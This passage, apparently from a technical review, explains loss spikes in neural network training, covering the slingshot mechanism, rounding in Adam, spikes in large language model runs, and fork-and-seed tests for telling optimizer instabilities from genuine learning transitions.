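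Tang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to confident predictions. Under cross-entropy, a confident network's loss is nearly flat close to the minimum but rises steeply about one update away. The Hessian describes only the flat part, so the network can look stable just before an update sharply increases the loss. Critical sharpness is computed from the actual loss at a distance, so it should detect these steep rises better.

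### The slingshot mechanism

Grokking experiments often show a special kind of spike late in training. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a small transformer on modular division using Adam without weight decay. It fitted the training data by about step 300, but validation accuracy started to improve only after step 100,000. Meanwhile, training went through a repeating cycle:

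1. The weights of the last layer grew rapidly while the loss stayed very low.
2. The training loss spiked.
3. The last layer stopped growing, the internal features changed quickly, and validation accuracy often jumped.

The curvature along the update peaked briefly near the spike. Thilak and colleagues suggested that growing weights eventually make the loss too sharp for Adam, which then abruptly moves the network into a different region.

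*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the trigger to rounding. A classifier gives each answer a score, and the gradients for these scores should add to zero. Once the right answer's score exceeds the others by about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its gradient to exactly zero. The wrong answers keep tiny gradients, so the sum is no longer zero, and the last layer's weights drift in a common direction. This drift and the average input to the layer reinforce each other and grow exponentially.

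Eventually, some examples' scores become less clear-cut and their gradients reappear. By then v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, is almost zero, so Adam takes a very large step. In one run, the typical update in the last layer jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the network's predictions became almost random.

Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed these spikes. In a narrow network that also oscillated early in training, switching to 64-bit training removed the late spikes but not the early oscillations. Raising the precision is therefore a simple test for whether rounding error causes a spike. The curvature peak that Thilak and colleagues saw is compatible with the rounding explanation, because curvature becomes substantial again when a network's predictions stop being confident.

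Weight decay and mini-batches normally suppress slingshots, so slingshots probably explain few loss spikes in large language models. In Liu and colleagues' language model, about 3% of tokens had exactly zero loss at each step, but higher numerical precision made the scores grow faster, not slower.

### Spikes in large runs

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on open language models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes spikes in training at a much larger scale. It counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. The largest model's final training history contains 154 spikes. Another 222 occurred on branches that were discarded when training resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In the first of the two training phases, half the spikes in the final history lasted four steps or fewer.

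The gradient norm gave almost no warning of loss spikes. A one-standard-deviation rise in its logarithm over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but rises 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. Even the ten-step signal may be the beginning of the spike.

Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Training resumed ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed this point without a spike, so the parameters or optimizer averages saved at step 199,500 probably contributed to the repeated spikes.

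*COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's researchers handled about 20 spikes in PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch that triggered each spike. This changed both the checkpoint and the data, so we can't tell which change mattered.

Behaviour can also change briefly without a loss spike. During mid-training of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy at one checkpoint fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and by about 15 on school mathematics. Both recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint, and the loss showed no matching spike. A change at a single checkpoint is therefore not enough to establish a transition.

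### What the optimizer's own numbers can reveal

Adam already stores m and v, so logging summaries of them takes almost no extra computation. Logging them separately for each layer is best, because v can collapse in one layer while the network-wide average barely changes. In the 10-million-parameter transformer of Bai and colleagues, v shrank in the embeddings and the attention value weights before each spike.

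| Quantity | What it can reveal | Why it is only a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| √v | A steady fall by a factor of √β₂ per step means that new gradients are too small to affect v | v measures squared gradients, not curvature, and depends on batch size |
| Update size divided by η, or \|m\|/√v | About 1 for a constant gradient, 0.23 for pure noise and 0.05 for a gradient that alternates in sign | Real gradients mix all three |
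| Dot product of gradient and update, gᵀu | A value near zero or below means that the update no longer follows the current slope | Mini-batch noise also lowers it |

The second row assumes β₁ = 0.9 and a stable v. The ratio can be much larger when a gradient returns after a long time near zero. With β₂ = 0.999, a constant returning gradient produces steps of up to about 6.6η, but with β₂ = 0.95 the maximum is about 1.1η. This helps explain why lowering β₂ reduced the number of spikes in the runs of Bai and colleagues.

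Unusually large updates can also come from parameters with no gradient history. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) studies a method that repeatedly removes some weights and activates others. The optimizer's running averages for a newly activated weight start empty, so the weight tends to take larger steps than its neighbours. The study suggests that these steps cause the spikes seen after each change.

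The output layer is worth plotting separately. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), replacing AdamW with SGD with momentum in that layer more than halved a spike score in a model with 162 million parameters. In a model with 404 million, the improvement was small compared with the variation between seeds.

With one extra forward pass, gᵀu can be used to measure curvature directly. If the loss were linear, an update u with learning rate η would lower it by ηgᵀu. Suppose this predicted fall is 0.02, but the loss on the same batch falls by only 0.005. To second order, curvature has cancelled 75% of the predicted improvement, so the directional sharpness is 75% of 2/η. If it exceeds 2/η, the step raises the loss. The measurement covers only one batch and one direction, so it can miss an instability that has only begun to grow.

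### A procedure for telling the events apart

No single statistic separates a transition from an instability, but five checks together usually can:

1. **Date the change in behaviour.** Measure a skill or a circuit on held-out data at closely spaced checkpoints. Note any scheduled change in data, learning rate or batch size. *COPUS*, for example, attributes some spikes to batch-size increases, because the learning rate rises at once while v takes several steps to adjust.
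2. **Compare curvature with the optimizer's limit.** Plot the raw sharpness, the preconditioned sharpness and the curvature along the update, together with the limits for the current learning rate.
3. **Fork the run before the event.** Copy the parameters, m, v and the data order. Continue one branch unchanged, halve the learning rate in a second, and in a third stop v from falling below its value at the fork.
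4. **Test again after recovery.** Check the same skill at several checkpoints once the loss has returned to its earlier trend.
5. **Repeat the run with other seeds.** See whether the change in behaviour and the spike still occur together.

The three kinds of event should respond differently:

| Check | Loss spike from falling v | Sharpness oscillation | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned sharpness | Stays above the limit for many steps | Hovers near the limit | Need not reach the limit |
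| Half the learning rate | The spike comes later or disappears | The oscillation moves to the higher limit | The change takes about twice as many steps |
| A floor under v | The spike disappears | The oscillation can continue | The change still happens |
| Held-out behaviour after recovery | Returns to its earlier trend | Follows its earlier trend | Stays changed |
| Other seeds | The timing varies widely | It recurs near the limit | The change recurs at a similar stage of learning |

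A learning-rate branch that is too short would show no spike even if the instability were still developing. Halving the rate doubles the limit, and with β₂ = 0.999, a falling v needs about 1,400 more steps to reach it. The floor under v is a more specific test, although it can also slow learning by keeping steps small.

Forks show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) points out that forks share one training history and that short comparisons exaggerate temporary effects. It therefore estimates effect sizes only from complete runs with several seeds.

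Comparing seeds is most informative when some runs share a data order. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) reports that ordinary ups and downs in the loss recur under the same data order, even with different starting weights, while spikes vary with the starting weights and β₂. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) recommends using many seeds because a few runs can miss unusual behaviour. In its grokking experiments, a small number of runs generalized sooner than the rest.

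### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A language model trains with AdamW at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so its limit is 38,000. At step 20,000 the loss jumps from 3.2 to 3.9, then recovers within 60 steps. Around the same time, accuracy at completing repeated random sequences, a test for induction heads, rises from 12% to 55%.

The raw sharpness is almost constant before the spike, but the preconditioned sharpness rises from 27,500 at step 19,200 to 41,000 at step 20,000. Over these 800 steps, √v falls by a third in several layers, which is the decrease expected when new gradients hardly affect it. The curvature data therefore point to an instability caused by v, but they don't explain the rise in accuracy.

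The researchers fork the run at step 19,000:

| Branch | Loss spike | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Step 20,000 | Step 20,000 |
| Half the learning rate | Step 21,400 | Step 21,000 |
| Floor under v | None | Step 20,100 |

Halving the learning rate separates the two events, and the floor removes the spike with almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy is still 56% at step 25,000. In five new runs with different seeds, accuracy rises between steps 18,500 and 22,000 every time, but only two of the runs have a spike near the rise. The rise in accuracy is a transition, and the spike happened to coincide with it in the original run, so the preconditioned sharpness would have been a false sign of the transition.

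If accuracy had stayed at 12% on the branch without a spike, the spike might have triggered the transition, or the floor might have prevented both the spike and the transition by slowing learning.

### When a spike triggers a lasting change

Several experiments suggest that spikes can have lasting effects. In the modular-division runs of Liu and colleagues, test accuracy stepped up with each slingshot and eventually reached 100%. Li and colleagues found that spikes can make neurons in the same layer develop similar input weights, which reduces the network's effective size. In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that smaller batches produced more spikes, better alignment with the input features that matter for the task, and better test performance. But batch size also changes the gradient noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes.

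A spike can also be harmful or have no effect. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on 1,800 sequences and saw four outcomes. After some spikes, both training and test loss resumed their earlier decline. After others, the test loss fell quickly, stopped improving, or never recovered along with the training loss. The curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit in all four cases, so exceeding it doesn't show whether a spike will change what the network has learned.

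The best-known evidence that slingshots cause grokking is Thilak and colleagues' finding that raising Adam's ε to 10⁻⁵ prevented both, even after 500,000 steps. But a large ε also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are tiny. Liu and colleagues measured average gradients of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before a spike, and for gradients that small, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes the steps almost 800 times smaller. The network may therefore have failed to grok because its weights had almost stopped changing, not because it lacked slingshots. Slingshots also aren't sufficient for grokking, since they appeared in networks that Tian and colleagues prevented from generalizing.

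A better test would start three branches just before a slingshot. The first would continue normally. The second would limit the size of the update at the spike and leave all other steps unchanged. The third would also limit that update, but would then move the parameters in a random direction, by the same distance as the missing jump. If accuracy rose only on the first branch, and this held at many slingshots and seeds, the particular jump would be a likely cause. If accuracy also rose on the third, any large disturbance might be enough. This second possibility is plausible because Xu found that a single large push halved the time to grokking on a bracket-matching task.

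A loss spike that triggers a lasting change in the network's computation is part of a real transition, even though the optimizer caused the spike. In that case, sharpness crossing the stability limit would help explain when the transition happened. The crossing still wouldn't be a signature of a transition, because sharpness also crosses that limit in spikes that have no lasting effect.
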